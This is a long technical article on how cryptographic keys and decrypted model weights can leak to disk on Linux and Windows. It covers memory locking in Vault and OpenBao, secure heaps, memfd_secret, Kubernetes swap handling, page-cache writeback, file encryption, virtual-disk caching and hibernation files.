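The original argument has also weakened since 2024. *PostgreSQL storage backend*, in OpenBao's version 2.7 documentation, describes PostgreSQL as a second storage option that is ready for production. PostgreSQL runs as a separate program, so mlockall would not load its database into memory. The swap limit still seems the better choice on Linux, because it covers the same secrets and uses less memory. OpenBao's proposal also notes that mlock never helped users on Windows or macOS, who had no advice about swap until the developers wrote some.

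### HashiCorp keeps the option

HashiCorp had more reason to keep the lock, because Vault still supports external storage. For those installations, it advises against disabling mlock unless the machine has encrypted swap or no swap. Locking also protects against administrators' mistakes. On the Ubuntu machines where swap encryption had silently failed, locked memory would have kept a Vault server's keys off the disk.

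Until version 1.20, disable_mlock was false by default, so Vault locked its memory unless someone changed the setting. From 1.20.0, administrators using Integrated Storage have to set a value explicitly, according to HashiCorp's *Important changes* for that version. They can still keep the lock by setting it to false. Ladlow (2025), who announced the release for the Vault team, listed this change under reliability improvements, which makes sense because the lock could crash the server.

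In version 2.0.1, Vault's official container image ran as an ordinary user and would not start without permission to lock memory, which many container platforms restrict. HashiCorp removed the requirement in 2.0.2, and in its *Important changes* for version 2 it tells administrators to set disable_mlock to true and to run Vault on machines with swap disabled or encrypted. According to the release notes in *github hashicorp/vault v2.0.2*, Vault in containers can no longer lock memory. Yet in its announcement of the same release, *Vault 2.0.2, 1.21.7, 1.20.12, and 1.19.18 released!*, HashiCorp still recommends locked memory "whenever possible", which users of the official image can't do.

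HashiCorp and OpenBao therefore now both advise disabling swap instead of locking memory for Integrated Storage and for containers. HashiCorp recommends disabling swap for the whole machine, while OpenBao advises against that and disables it for one service.

### Locks that fail quietly

Vault's early refusal to start was inconvenient, but it alerted the administrator that memory locking had failed. Other software starts anyway. For example, the company Chainguard documents that its own Vault image prints a warning and starts without locking memory if it lacks the permission.

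nodedb_wal's *secure_mem.rs*, a source file from a database project, does the same for a single 32-byte key. Its comments justify this by saying that an unlocked key could reach the disk only under extreme memory pressure. That understates the risk. The kernel swaps out idle pages first, so an ordinary shortage may be enough to move a key that the server read only at startup.

An installation template can also override an administrator's choice. In a forum thread titled *Production hardening*, a user running Vault on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, reported that the template set disable_mlock to true and ignored the user's own value of false. The user then edited the template. An administrator can check whether a process has locked memory by reading the VmLck line in /proc/PID/status, where PID is the process number. The line gives the amount of locked memory in kilobytes.

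### Copies that the lock misses

mlockall locks memory only for the process that calls it. Vault's plugins run as separate processes, and HashiCorp tells administrators to give each one its own permission to lock memory. Vault also hands passwords and keys to other programs, and its lock does not cover their copies.

A program that locks only its key can also leave copies of it unlocked elsewhere in its own memory. For example, when a model server fetches a key over an encrypted connection, the network library decrypts the message into its own buffer. The program extracts the key from the message as text and converts it to 32 bytes, and the cipher makes its key schedule from them. If the program locks only the 32 bytes, the kernel can still move the buffer, the text and the key schedule to swap.

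Locking memory also does not keep its contents out of a core dump, a file in which the operating system may save a crashed program's memory for debugging. HashiCorp warns that anyone who can force a crash and read this file may obtain Vault's encryption keys. On Linux, setting RLIMIT_CORE to zero stops the system from writing this file.

Hibernation is another gap, and *mlock(2)* warns that suspending a laptop to disk saves a copy of memory "regardless of memory locks".

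### Small heaps for keys

Cryptographic libraries offer secure heaps, which are close to the separate area that OpenBao's developers had in mind. A secure heap is a small region of memory that a library locks once and uses only for keys and similar secrets. This avoids locking all of the process's memory with mlockall, and the library controls when it unlocks each page. The common C libraries differ mainly in how they divide the region and in what happens if the kernel refuses to lock it.

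| Library | How it allocates | If the kernel refuses the lock |
|---|---|---|
| libgcrypt, used by the encryption program GnuPG | One pool, usually a few tens of kilobytes | Prints a warning about insecure memory and continues |
| libsodium | Separate pages for each secret, with inaccessible pages on both sides | Continues without telling the program |
| OpenSSL | One heap, whose size the program chooses | Returns a code that the program can check |

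libsodium's inaccessible pages protect against a different attack. If a bug makes the program read past the end of a neighbouring buffer, the program crashes instead of revealing the key. Each secret takes at least one locked page, so the default limit of 8 MB is enough for about 2,000 keys. libgcrypt packs many secrets into one pool and uses less memory, but if the pool fills up and the program has allowed it to grow, the additional memory is not locked.

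OpenSSL's secure heap is off by default, and a program has to create it before loading any keys. Otherwise the same functions return ordinary memory. Even with the heap on, OpenSSL uses it mainly for long-term storage of private keys, and intermediate results of a calculation may end up elsewhere. All three libraries can protect only what a program puts in the heap. If a program reads a key into an ordinary buffer and then copies it to a secure heap, the first copy stays exposed until the program overwrites it.

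Secure heaps work best in a small program that does little besides manage keys, such as ssh-agent. Vault is harder to protect this way because it handles thousands of secrets, many of them as ordinary text that passes through general-purpose Go code.

### Memory the kernel leaves out of its own map

The kernel normally maps all physical memory and can use this map to read any page of any program. Linux 5.14, released in 2021, added the memfd_secret system call, which gives a program memory whose pages the kernel removes from its map. Only processes that have the memory open can see those pages. Before version 6.5, an administrator had to turn the feature on at startup.

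The pages never go to swap, and they count towards the locked-memory limit. Other programs cannot read them through the usual debugging interfaces, even when running as root. An intruder with root can still take control of the program and make it read its own memory, or load code into the kernel that restores the pages to the kernel's memory map.

memfd_secret also fixes two of mlock's problems. A child process shares the same physical pages as its parent, even after one of them writes, so when the parent overwrites a key, the child's view of it changes too. And Linux refuses to hibernate while any program has such memory open.

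A single program with one memfd_secret page can stop the whole machine from hibernating. The server in the kernel documentation's example, which has 30 seconds of battery left, would lose all its unsaved work. An administrator who depends on hibernation may therefore want to avoid programs that use memfd_secret. The kernel can also block only its own hibernation. If it runs in a virtual machine, the host can still save a copy of that machine's memory.

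### From 32 bytes to 140 GB

A key fits in one locked page, but the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section takes 140 GB, roughly 17,000 times the default limit on locked memory. To lock the model, the server needs CAP_IPC_LOCK or a much higher limit, and the machine needs enough memory left for everything else it runs.

The extra copies made during loading add to this. Zhu and colleagues' loader peaked at about 181 GiB for an encrypted model of 32 billion parameters. If it had called mlockall on a server with 192 GiB of memory, only about 11 GiB would have remained for the operating system and other programs. The kernel could not have moved any of the extra copies to swap, and might have had to kill a program to free memory.

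Some people already lock model weights in memory, but for speed. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, maps the model file into memory, so the kernel can drop pages of it when memory runs short. Its --mlock option prevents this by locking the weights. Most models need all of their weights for every token (a word or part of a word) they produce, so if the kernel had dropped 10 GB of the weights, a drive that reads 5 GB per second would add at least two seconds to each token.

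The option adds no secrecy for an ordinary model file, because the weights are already on the disk. If a modified version of llama.cpp decrypted the model into anonymous memory, the same lock would keep the plaintext out of swap. If llama.cpp can't lock the memory, though, it prints a warning and continues. That is reasonable for an option meant to improve speed, but someone who needs secrecy would want the program to stop. The option also doesn't lock the memory that holds users' prompts and the model's intermediate results.

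Model servers with GPUs use a stricter kind of locking when they transfer data. A GPU reads main memory by physical address, so the kernel must not move a page during the transfer. mlock keeps a page in memory but lets the kernel move it to another physical address. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, therefore provides page-locked, or pinned, buffers whose physical addresses stay fixed. Transfers from these buffers are faster because the driver doesn't have to copy the data into its own pinned buffer first.

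Pinning keeps decrypted weights out of swap while they are in a pinned buffer, although that is not its purpose. It doesn't protect the loader's other copies. PyTorch keeps pinned buffers for reuse after a transfer, so plaintext can remain in them until the program overwrites it. Programs can't solve this with memfd_secret, because the driver cannot pin its pages for a transfer.

If a server runs its model entirely on GPUs, it needs the plaintext weights in main memory only while it loads them. The loader can overwrite each part as soon as the GPU has it, then overwrite the key after the last part. A limit like OpenBao's MemorySwapMax=0 stops the kernel from swapping out the loader's memory during loading, including copies that libraries make without the programmer's knowledge. A server that keeps some weights in main memory because they do not fit on its GPUs needs that limit for as long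 as it runs.

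## Swap on Kubernetes nodes

OpenBao's service file limits swap for one program. Many model servers run under Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called nodes. The nodes' administrator decides about swap for all the programs on them. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods, and on each node a program called the kubelet manages the pods.

For years the kubelet refused to start on a Linux node that had swap, because its developers could not guarantee or measure a pod's memory if some of it might be on disk. The refusal also kept keys from being written to swap on every cluster with the default settings, though the developers were not thinking of secrecy. It even covers zram, which normally writes nothing to a disk, so Fedora users have to remove zram or change the kubelet's settings before the kubelet will start.

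### Why users wanted swap

Kubernetes' *KEP-2400*, the design proposal for swap support, collects requests from a discussion that began in 2017. One user reported needing three times as much memory without swap. Others had to pay all the time for memory that only an occasional job needed. Some programs load a lot into memory at startup and rarely use it again, so the kernel could move it to disk without slowing them down.

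A model server's loading buffers and key are in the pages that can be swapped out with the least overhead, but these are also the pages the model's owner most wants to keep off the disk.

Kubernetes introduced swap support as an experimental feature in version 1.22, in August 2021, and made it stable in version 1.34 four years later. Karuppasamy (2025), in *Exception request for KEP-2400*, argued against another delay because users needed swap for programs with large or uneven memory demands. He also noted that the developers had dropped planned changes to how Kubernetes removes pods when memory runs short.

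Upgrading to Kubernetes 1.34 does not turn swap on. The kubelet still refuses to start on a node with swap unless the administrator sets `failSwapOn` to false, and even then containers get no swap by default, according to the release announcement. But Kubernetes now supports swap for administrators who want it, so a pod's owner can no longer assume that its node has none.

### Secret volumes and tmpfs

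Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. A pod can receive a Secret as a volume, which its containers see as a directory of files. The kubelet puts these files in a tmpfs, a file system held in memory, to keep them off the node's disk.

That works only while the node has no swap. A tmpfs file has no copy on disk, so the kernel can free its pages only by writing them to swap, as it does with anonymous pages. tmpfs allows this by default, according to the Linux manual page *tmpfs(5)*. Its predecessor, ramfs, never used swap but had no size limit.

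The noswap mount option stops the kernel from swapping out a tmpfs's pages. Kubernetes' documentation dates the option to Linux 6.3, but Chamberlain (2023), the kernel developer who added it, and *tmpfs(5)* both give 6.4. Remounting a tmpfs cannot change the setting, so a volume that the kubelet mounted without noswap stays that way until someone recreates the pod.

Limiting a container's swap would not protect its Secret files. Linux counts each page against the cgroup of the process that first wrote it. The kubelet writes the Secret files before the container starts, so they count as the kubelet's memory and the container's limit does not apply to them.

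Kubernetes developers added noswap to the kubelet in May 2024, in time for version 1.31. Before then, nodes using the experimental swap support could write Secret volumes to disk. If the swap was unencrypted, some of those Secrets may still be on disk.

### The kubelet's check

The kubelet decides at startup whether it can use noswap:

1. It looks for active swap in /proc/swaps, a file in which the kernel lists its swap devices, using a function documented by Kubernetes (2024). If it finds any and `failSwapOn` is true, it exits with an error.
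2. Otherwise it reads the kernel's version number. If the kernel is recent enough, the kubelet assumes that noswap works and uses it for Secret volumes and other memory-backed volumes.
3. On an older kernel, it tries to mount an empty tmpfs with noswap. The version number alone does not settle the matter, because distributions such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Ubuntu often add new features to old kernels.
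4. If the mount succeeds, the kubelet deletes the test file system and uses noswap from then on.
5. If the kernel rejects the option as unknown, the kubelet logs a warning that memory-backed volumes might swap to disk. It then continues, and mounts the volumes without noswap.

Kubernetes' *Swap memory management* and *Linux Kernel Version Requirements* both give 6.3 as the version in the second step. Kubernetes' source code correctly uses 6.4, the kernel release that added noswap. Kubernetes' *Security For Linux Nodes* (2025) also recommends 6.3 or later for nodes with swap, but on 6.3 the kubelet ends up at the fifth step unless the distribution has added noswap to that kernel. The kernel also doesn't allow noswap in an unprivileged user namespace, so a kubelet that runs without root privileges cannot use it on any version.

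Unexpected swap in the first step stops the kubelet, so the administrator has to deal with it. A missing noswap option in the fifth step only adds a line to the node's log, which the pod's owner usually cannot read. The owner can still check from inside the container, because /proc/mounts lists the options of each mounted file system, and a protected Secret volume has noswap among them.

The kubelet checks for swap only when it starts. If someone turns swap on later, the kubelet does not detect it until the next restart.

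### Which containers may swap

On a node with swap, the administrator chooses between two settings. NoSwap, the default, prevents containers from using swap. LimitedSwap lets some containers use it, up to a limit that the kubelet calculates. An earlier setting, UnlimitedSwap, let containers use swap without a limit, and the developers removed it because a container could fill the swap area and make the node fail.

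Both settings work through `memory.swap.max`, a file that Linux provides for each cgroup to limit the total swap its processes may use. Once they reach the limit, the kernel stops swapping out their anonymous pages, so a value of zero prevents swapping from the start. OpenBao's `MemorySwapMax=0` makes systemd write a zero to the same file. On a Kubernetes node, the kubelet passes the value to the container runtime, the program that creates the containers, which writes it to the file. The file exists only in cgroups version 2, and Kubernetes gives containers no swap on nodes with version 1.

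Lowering the limit of a running group does not promptly move pages already in swap back into memory. An administrator who discovers the problem late should therefore also restart the container, although the old data will still remain on the disk.

Under LimitedSwap, a pod's access to swap depends on its service class, which Kubernetes determines from the requests and limits set for the pod's containers. A request is the amount of memory or processor time Kubernetes sets aside for a container, and a limit is the most the container may use.

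| Service class | Requests and limits | Swap under LimitedSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | Every container's memory and CPU requests equal its limits | None |
| Burstable | At least one request or limit, but not enough for Guaranteed | Yes, up to the calculated limit |
| BestEffort | None | None |

Kubernetes denies swap to Guaranteed pods because they usually run programs that need their memory immediately, and to BestEffort pods because they have no memory request from which the kubelet can calculate a swap limit. It also denies swap to high-priority pods, and to any container in a Burstable pod if that container's memory request equals its memory limit.

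For the remaining containers, the limit is:

swap limit = (container's memory request / node's memory) × swap available to pods

For example, a container might request 16 GiB on a node with 128 GiB of memory and 32 GiB of swap available to pods. Because it requests one eighth of the node's memory, it may use one eighth of that swap, or 4 GiB. The limit is meant to share swap fairly, and it does little for secrecy because 4 GiB holds about a million pages and a key can fit in one page.

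A container can also swap while the node has plenty of free memory, because the kernel reclaims a container's pages when that container reaches its own memory limit. Suppose Zhu and colleagues' loader, which peaks at about 181 GiB, runs in a container with a 64 GiB request and a 176 GiB limit, on a node with 512 GiB of memory and 64 GiB of swap. The formula allows the container 8 GiB of swap. The loader needs about 5 GiB more than its limit, so the kernel moves roughly that much to swap, probably including decrypted weights, and the model loads normally. Without swap, the kernel would kill the loader and someone would investigate. The design proposal acknowledges more generally that swap can "hide a problem" with a container's memory limit.

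The owner of a model server can keep its container from using swap by setting the container's memory request equal to its memory limit. This works whatever swap setting the administrator chose for the node, and the program needs no special privilege. But Kubernetes then reserves enough memory for the loading peak for as long as the server runs.

### Copies outside the volume

A Secret volume protects only the files in it. When a program reads a key from the volume, it copies the key into its heap, and noswap does not apply to the heap. Under NoSwap the copy is safe because the container has no swap. Under LimitedSwap the kernel can write the copy to disk unless the container is exempt or the program has locked the page with mlock.

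Some keys never pass through a Secret volume. A pod can receive a Secret as an environment variable, which puts it in the process's ordinary memory. In the attestation scheme from the first section, the model key arrives over the network and also goes into the program's ordinary memory. Only the container's swap limit helps keep these keys out of swap.

Programs outside the pods, including the kubelet, can swap even under NoSwap. The kubelet keeps copies of the Secrets that its pods use. A node could mount every Secret volume with noswap and allow no container to swap, but still write the same Secrets to disk from the kubelet's memory.

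The proposal requires the kubelet to set `memory.swap.max` to zero for the node's system programs to guarantee that they do not swap. Released versions leave this to the administrator, and the documentation suggests it mainly because swapping slows those programs down. Setting the limit on the system slice, the cgroup that normally contains the kubelet and other system services, keeps the kubelet's copies in memory. It should also protect Secret volumes on a kernel without noswap, because their pages count toward the kubelet's memory use.

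The nodes that run the cluster's control programs need the same care. One of these programs, the API server, handles every Secret in the cluster, while the kubelet on an ordinary node normally handles only those for its own pods. Kubernetes' developers recommend running control nodes without swap, again for performance. Yet in their documentation, the sample output of a command that displays swap use lists 16 MiB of the API server's memory in swap.

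Encrypting swap would make all of these copies unreadable on a stolen drive, but the kubelet neither sets up encryption nor checks for it. The developers consider it a matter for the operating system and strongly recommend that administrators encrypt swap themselves. Itamar Holder's article on the Kubernetes blog gives commands first for an unencrypted swap file, then for a 4 GiB swap file encrypted with a random key from /dev/urandom.

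A pod's owner also has little control over where the pod runs. The scheduler, which assigns pods to nodes, ignores swap, so it may place a pod on a node with swap even if other nodes have none. Administrators can prevent this with a taint, a mark on a node that keeps off every pod not explicitly set to tolerate it. The proposal lists per-pod swap settings and swap-aware scheduling as possible later projects.

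### Changes in version 1.37

The newest release, version 1.37 from August 2026, appears to leave the swap rules unchanged, but three of the features Kubernetes (2026) announced affect what can reach a disk.

Memory QoS is now on by default and can protect a container's requested memory from reclaim, but administrators have to opt into that protection separately. It covers an amount of memory rather than particular pages, so if a container uses more than it requested, the kernel can still reclaim an idle page that holds a key.

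An experimental feature lets users resize a memory-backed volume while its pod is running. The kubelet does this by remounting the existing tmpfs. A remount cannot turn noswap off, so a volume mounted with that option should stay out of swap after resizing.

The release also adds experimental support for checkpointing a pod and restoring it later. The checkpoint has to include the memory of the pod's programs so that they can resume where they stopped, and this includes any keys and decrypted weights held in that memory. Neither noswap nor a swap limit of zero keeps them out of the checkpoint.

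## The page cache and a decrypted model file

A swap limit of zero keeps a container's anonymous pages off the disk, but it has no effect on files. If a loader decrypts a model's weights and saves them to a temporary file for an inference program that can't decrypt them, writeback can still put the decrypted weights on the disk.

Most or all of a decrypted 140 GB model file usually reaches the disk, even if the loader deletes the file as soon as the inference program has read it. This happens although the file exists for only a minute or two.

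### When the kernel writes dirty pages

On ext4, a common Linux file system, nothing is written to disk when the loader first writes to the file. The ext4 developer Jan Kara (2021) explains in *Fast commits for ext4* that the file system waits to choose disk blocks for the data until the kernel starts writing out the dirty pages, which is called delayed allocation.

Background kernel threads called flusher threads do the writing. Four settings control when they start. Van Riel and Morreale define these settings in *Documentation for /proc/sys/vm/*, and the default values are in the kernel source file *mm/page-writeback.c* (Torvalds, Zijlstra and Morton, 2002).

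| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| dirty_writeback_centisecs | 5 seconds | How often the flusher threads wake up to look for old data |
| dirty_expire_centisecs | 30 seconds | The age at which dirty data becomes due for writing |
| dirty_background_ratio | 10% of available memory | The amount of dirty data at which the threads start writing regardless of age |
| dirty_ratio | 20% of available memory | The amount at which programs that write have to wait for the disk |

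Available memory here means free pages plus the page cache, minus a small reserve. It leaves out the heaps of running programs, so the thresholds fall as programs use more memory.

### A 140 GB file on a 512 GB machine

Suppose about 500 GB of the machine's memory is available, and the loader decrypts and writes 2 GB per second. The background threshold is then 50 GB, and the loader reaches it after 25 seconds. The flusher threads start writing to disk while the loader still has 90 GB left to write.

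If the drive also writes 2 GB per second, it needs 70 seconds to write the whole file and finishes at second 95. The loader finishes writing to the page cache at second 70. If the inference program then takes 30 seconds to load the weights from the cache, the loader deletes the file at second 100, five seconds after the complete copy reached the disk.

A slower drive helps only partly. As dirty data approaches the 20% limit, the kernel pauses the loader for up to 200 milliseconds at a time. No more than about 100 GB can wait in memory, so at least 40 GB must reach the drive before the loader finishes writing. A drive that writes 1 GB per second writes another 30 GB in the half minute that the inference program takes to load, so at least half of the model is on the drive when the loader deletes the file.

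On a server with 2 TB of memory, the background threshold is around 200 GB, and this file alone never reaches it. The age limit applies instead, and Linux counts the age from the moment the file first became dirty, so the flusher threads start writing it to disk between seconds 30 and 35. By second 100 they have written about 130 GB.

The thresholds can also be much lower than these figures. If the loader keeps a second copy of the weights in its heap, available memory on the 512 GB machine falls to about 360 GB and the background threshold to 36 GB. The kernel also calculates separate limits for each control group (Torvalds et al.). In a container limited to 64 GB, writing to disk can begin after roughly 6 GB, or about three seconds.

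An administrator could try to delay these writes by setting the wake-up interval to zero, which turns off periodic writing. But the thresholds still apply, any program can still request a flush, and a crash would lose much more of everyone else's unsaved work.

### A key file deleted after two seconds

The contents of a small file, by contrast, may never reach the disk if the file is deleted soon enough. Suppose the decryption tool reads its key from a file, so the loader saves the 32-byte model key in one and deletes the file two seconds later. One dirty page does not bring the machine near the background threshold, and the page is still 28 seconds short of the age limit. Because of delayed allocation, the file system has not yet assigned the key a place on the disk. When the loader deletes the file, the kernel discards the page without writing it. The file's name may still reach the disk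 in the file system's records.

This is true only if no program still has the file open. Linux lets a program delete a file's name and keep using its contents, which some programs do with temporary files so that nothing remains after a crash. The file exists until the last program closes it, and until then the kernel keeps writing its dirty pages to disk on the usual schedule. A loader that deletes the key file immediately but holds it open for a minute will probably put the key on the disk.

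Several other events can cause the kernel to write the key within those two seconds:

- A program calls fsync, which makes the kernel write a file immediately and wait for the drive to confirm. Careful libraries do this after every save to protect against power loss. A program can also flush the whole file system, and developers note in a comment in the Linux kernel source that users without special privileges can do so.
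- The loader saves the key under a temporary name and then renames it over an existing file. By default ext4 recognises this pattern and starts writing the new contents early, so that a crash cannot leave an empty file.
- Memory runs short, and the kernel starts writing dirty pages without waiting for them to age.
- Another program pushes the machine over the background threshold. The flusher threads take the oldest dirty files first, so a key file created just before a 140 GB weight file would be near the front of the queue.
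- The administrator has turned off delayed allocation or turned on data journalling.

A journal is an area of the disk where the file system records changes before making them, so that it can repair itself after a crash. By default, ext4 journals only its own records, such as file names and block locations. With the option data=journal, it also journals the contents of files, generally verbatim according to the Linux kernel's *Journal (jbd2)*. ext4 normally commits its journal every five seconds, so on a busy machine there would be about a 40% chance of a commit during the two seconds that the key file exists.

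Deleting a file does not erase a key copied from it into the journal, which stays there until newer entries overwrite it. The journal can be as large as 10,240,000 blocks, or about 42 GB with 4,096-byte blocks, so overwriting a key can take a while. An administrator can use a system call to finish all pending journal entries and then fill the journal with zeros or tell the drive to discard it. The Linux kernel documentation suggests this for organisations that have promised to delete content by a deadline.

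Deleting a key file quickly is therefore worth doing, but the loader cannot detect whether the key had already been written to disk. Passing the key through a pipe or keeping it in locked memory avoids this uncertainty.

### What deletion leaves on the disk

Once the kernel has written the file to disk, deleting it removes its name and marks its blocks as free but doesn't overwrite them. The plaintext stays on the disk until the file system reuses the blocks or the drive erases them, and recovery software can often read it in the meantime.

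A deleted model file is also much easier to use than pages from swap. In Hugging Face's safetensors, a widely used format for model weights, each file starts with a header that lists every tensor's name, shape, number format and position. File systems try to keep large files in long unbroken runs, so a thief who finds the header can expect much of the model to follow in order.

The Linux kernel's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* warns about a similar case, in which a user moves an unencrypted file into an encrypted directory. The move is a copy followed by a deletion, so the original may remain recoverable in free space. Programs such as shred, which overwrite a file before deleting it, do not work reliably on every file system and drive. The document therefore recommends keeping files encrypted from the start. For the loader, this means writing the temporary file to encrypted storage,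 or to a tmpfs mounted with noswap if the machine has enough memory.

Writing to the control file drop_caches makes the kernel drop clean pages from the page cache, but not dirty ones. Van Riel and Morreale suggest running the sync command first so that the kernel can drop more pages. An administrator who does this to remove a decrypted model from memory will first write all of it to disk.

### Mapped weight files

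What happens to a page of a mapped file depends on whether the program changes it and on the type of mapping.

The kernel can drop an unchanged page, as it can any clean file-backed page. If the program changes a page in a shared mapping, the page becomes dirty and the kernel writes the change to the file. In a private mapping, the kernel gives the program its own copy of the page at the first change. This copy is anonymous, so the kernel never writes it to the file but can write it to swap.

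The safetensors loader for PyTorch uses a private mapping. This has little effect on secrecy for an unencrypted model, since the weights are already on disk and most programs only read them. But if a program changes weights in place, for instance to merge in a fine-tuned update, the changed pages become anonymous and can reach swap. If the owner distributes the base model freely but keeps the update secret, those pages contain the secret part.

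The type of mapping matters much more if a loader maps the encrypted file and decrypts it in place, which saves memory by avoiding a second 140 GB buffer. With a private mapping, each page becomes anonymous as the loader decrypts it. The file on disk still holds ciphertext, but the plaintext needs the same protection from swap as heap memory.

With a shared mapping, the same loop replaces the encrypted model on the disk with the plaintext, and nobody deletes the file. In C, the shared and private versions differ by one word in the call that creates the mapping. The developer would probably notice at the next start, when the loader tried to decrypt plaintext and produced garbage, but by then the plaintext has been on the disk for as long as the server was running. Opening the model file read-only prevents this mistake, because the kernel then refuses to create a writable shared mapping but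 still allows a writable private one.

Locking the pages with mlock would not stop the kernel from writing dirty pages to their file.

### Where file encryption acts

If the loader writes its temporary file to encrypted storage, the kernel still flushes it on the same schedule, but ciphertext reaches the disk. Linux has three common ways to encrypt storage, and all of them keep plaintext in the page cache.

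| System | Where it encrypts | In the page cache | Readable on the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| dm-crypt | Below the file system, for a whole disk or partition | Plaintext | Almost nothing |
| fscrypt | Inside the file system, for chosen directories | Plaintext | File sizes, permissions and times |
| eCryptfs | In an extra file system stacked on an ordinary one | Plaintext and ciphertext | File sizes (roughly), permissions and times |

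dm-crypt encrypts everything the file system writes, including its journal and the blocks of files it later deletes. fscrypt is a library that ext4 and a few other file systems use to encrypt the contents and names of files. Someone who reads the disk could see that a file of 140 GB existed, and when, but not what was in it. ext4 also does not use data journalling for fscrypt files, so the contents do not go through the journal.

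eCryptfs needs the most memory. It keeps a decrypted page for the program and an encrypted one for the file system underneath, so a 140 GB model could take up 280 GB of page cache. fscrypt avoids the second copy. When it writes a dirty page, it encrypts the data into a temporary buffer and sends that to the disk, because programs still need the plaintext page. When it reads, it loads ciphertext into the page cache and decrypts it there.

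File encryption does not protect the copy of the weights in the inference program's heap, so the machine also needs encrypted swap or a swap limit.

A temporary model file is best encrypted with a key that nobody saves. An administrator can set up a scratch partition with dm-crypt and a random key, as for swap, so that the key disappears at power-off. With fscrypt, the loader can generate a new master key for each load and remove it afterwards. The kernel derives a separate key for each file from this master key and a random 16-byte value stored with the file. Once the master key and the derived keys are gone, the ciphertext left in the freed blocks can't be decrypted.

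fscrypt has a limited purpose, however. It protects the data if someone copies the disk once while the machine is off. While the key is loaded, ordinary file permissions are all that separates the plaintext from other users, and root can read everything. The Linux kernel documentation also does not guarantee secrecy if an attacker can alter the file system before its owner uses it again. A malicious host can do this to a guest's disk at any time.

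### Removing an fscrypt key

When a program removes an fscrypt key, the kernel first wipes the master key so that nobody can use it to open more files. It then tries to evict the cached plaintext. It can't evict files with dirty pages, so it first flushes the entire file system. The flush writes encrypted files to disk as ciphertext, but it also writes out unencrypted files on the same file system. If the loader has just saved a model key in one of its unencrypted directories, removing the fscrypt key writes the model key to disk in plaintext.

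After the flush, the kernel evicts every cached file that no program is using and wipes its key. Files in use keep their keys and cached pages. An inference program that maps the decrypted file keeps it in use for as long as the program runs, so the loader's request only partly succeeds. The call still returns success and reports the incomplete removal only in a status flag, so the loader has to check the flag and repeat the request after the program closes the file.

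Even when a file is evicted, the kernel frees its pages without overwriting them, so someone who can read kernel memory may still recover parts of the plaintext. The Linux boot option init_on_free=1 makes the kernel zero pages as it frees them, which slows the system somewhat. Each program is responsible for clearing the copies in its own memory, including any copies of the master key.

This is still an improvement on older kernels. According to the Linux 5.1 kernel documentation, users could open recently accessed files even after someone had evicted the key.

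Some newer processors, mostly in phones, can encrypt data on its way to the drive and keep the raw file-contents keys out of main memory. The kernel holds only a wrapped form of each key, which works until the next restart. An attacker who copies kernel memory therefore gets no file-contents key that they could use later, but the page cache still holds the plaintext of the files.

### Direct I/O

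A program can ask to bypass the page cache by opening a file with the O_DIRECT flag. Data then moves directly between the program's buffer and the drive. Some model loaders read this way for speed, since they need each part of the file only once.

Reading a file with direct I/O leaves one fewer copy in memory. If the file is on encrypted storage, the plaintext goes only into the program's buffer. But that buffer is normally anonymous memory, so the kernel can swap it out after the read, whereas it would have dropped a page from the cache without writing it to swap.

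Direct I/O is worse than the page cache for writing plaintext. It removes the delay in which deleting the file could stop the data from reaching the drive, so the two-second key file would be on the disk almost at once. A developer who chose O_DIRECT to avoid leaving a key in the page cache would lose the only chance of keeping it off the disk.

The kernel may also use the page cache despite the O_DIRECT flag. Direct I/O works on fscrypt files only if the file system has inline encryption turned on, either in hardware or through a software substitute, and every request is aligned to the file system's blocks. Otherwise, according to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel falls back to buffered I/O. The program receives its data without an error, and the plaintext goes into the page cache.

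A patch to this documentation by Biggers describes a newer arrangement in which ext4 and f2fs, another Linux file system, have the kernel's block layer encrypt file contents. Buffered reads still leave plaintext in the page cache, and direct reads still put it in the program's buffer.

### The host's cache beneath a virtual disk

In a virtual machine, the guest's disk is often a large file on the host. On many Linux hosts, a program called QEMU carries out the guest's disk requests. When the guest's kernel writes a dirty page to its virtual disk, QEMU writes the data to that file, and by default the host's kernel puts it in the host's page cache. The data then waits again to be written to disk, this time under the host's settings.

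Deleting the file in the guest does not cancel a write that has already left the guest. Suppose the guest writes part of the decrypted model at second 26 and deletes the file at second 27. The host receives no notice of the deletion, so it still writes the data to its disk some seconds later. The guest can send a discard request for the freed blocks, but this helps only if the host is set up to act on it. The key file from the earlier example is safer because if the guest deletes it before its own kernel writes it, the host never receives it.

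Direct I/O in the guest bypasses only the guest's page cache. A separate QEMU setting, cache=none, opens the disk file with direct I/O on the host, so the plaintext skips the host's page cache but reaches the host's drive sooner. With cache=unsafe, QEMU ignores the guest's flush requests, so even fsync in the guest does not guarantee that the data is on the drive.

Where the encryption happens determines what the host can read. If the host encrypts its own drives with dm-crypt, a stolen drive is unreadable, but the host can still read the guest's data as plaintext in its page cache and in the guest's disk file. A backup of that file is plaintext too, unless the backup software encrypts it. If the guest runs dm-crypt or fscrypt and keeps the key from the host, QEMU receives only ciphertext for the model file, and so do the host's page cache, its drive and any backups.

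## Windows hibernation files and the BitLocker flaw of 2025

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, uses a driver to encrypt whatever the file system writes, much as dm-crypt does on Linux. But Windows writes a hibernation image without going through the file system, so BitLocker needs a second driver to encrypt it. In January 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw that let an attacker with access to the disk make Windows leave out this second driver and write the image in plaintext.

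### How Windows writes the file

Windows keeps its hibernation image in hiberfil.sys, a protected file in the root of the system drive. *Windows 11 Hibernation on ARM64*, posted in June 2026, describes the process in detail, based on disassembled Windows code. Its author, Twinkle, is an AI agent that writes on the site of Matt Suiche, a security researcher who helped document the format in 2007. Sylve, Marziale and Richard (2016), in *Modern windows hibernation file analysis*, had already described the same basic structure from files they collected on earlier versions.

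According to Twinkle, Windows goes through these steps:

1. It powers down devices, stops every processor but one and blocks interrupts, so that nothing changes memory during the copy.
2. It selects the pages that the kernel and programs are using, and leaves out free pages and device memory.
3. It saves the processor's registers, including the location of the kernel's page tables, which translate the addresses that software uses into physical ones.
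4. It compresses the pages in blocks of up to 16 pages (64 KB) and writes each block with a list of the physical addresses its pages came from. If compression doesn't make a block smaller, Windows stores it as it is.
5. It fills in the file's header, sets a flag that makes the next start a resume, and turns the power off.

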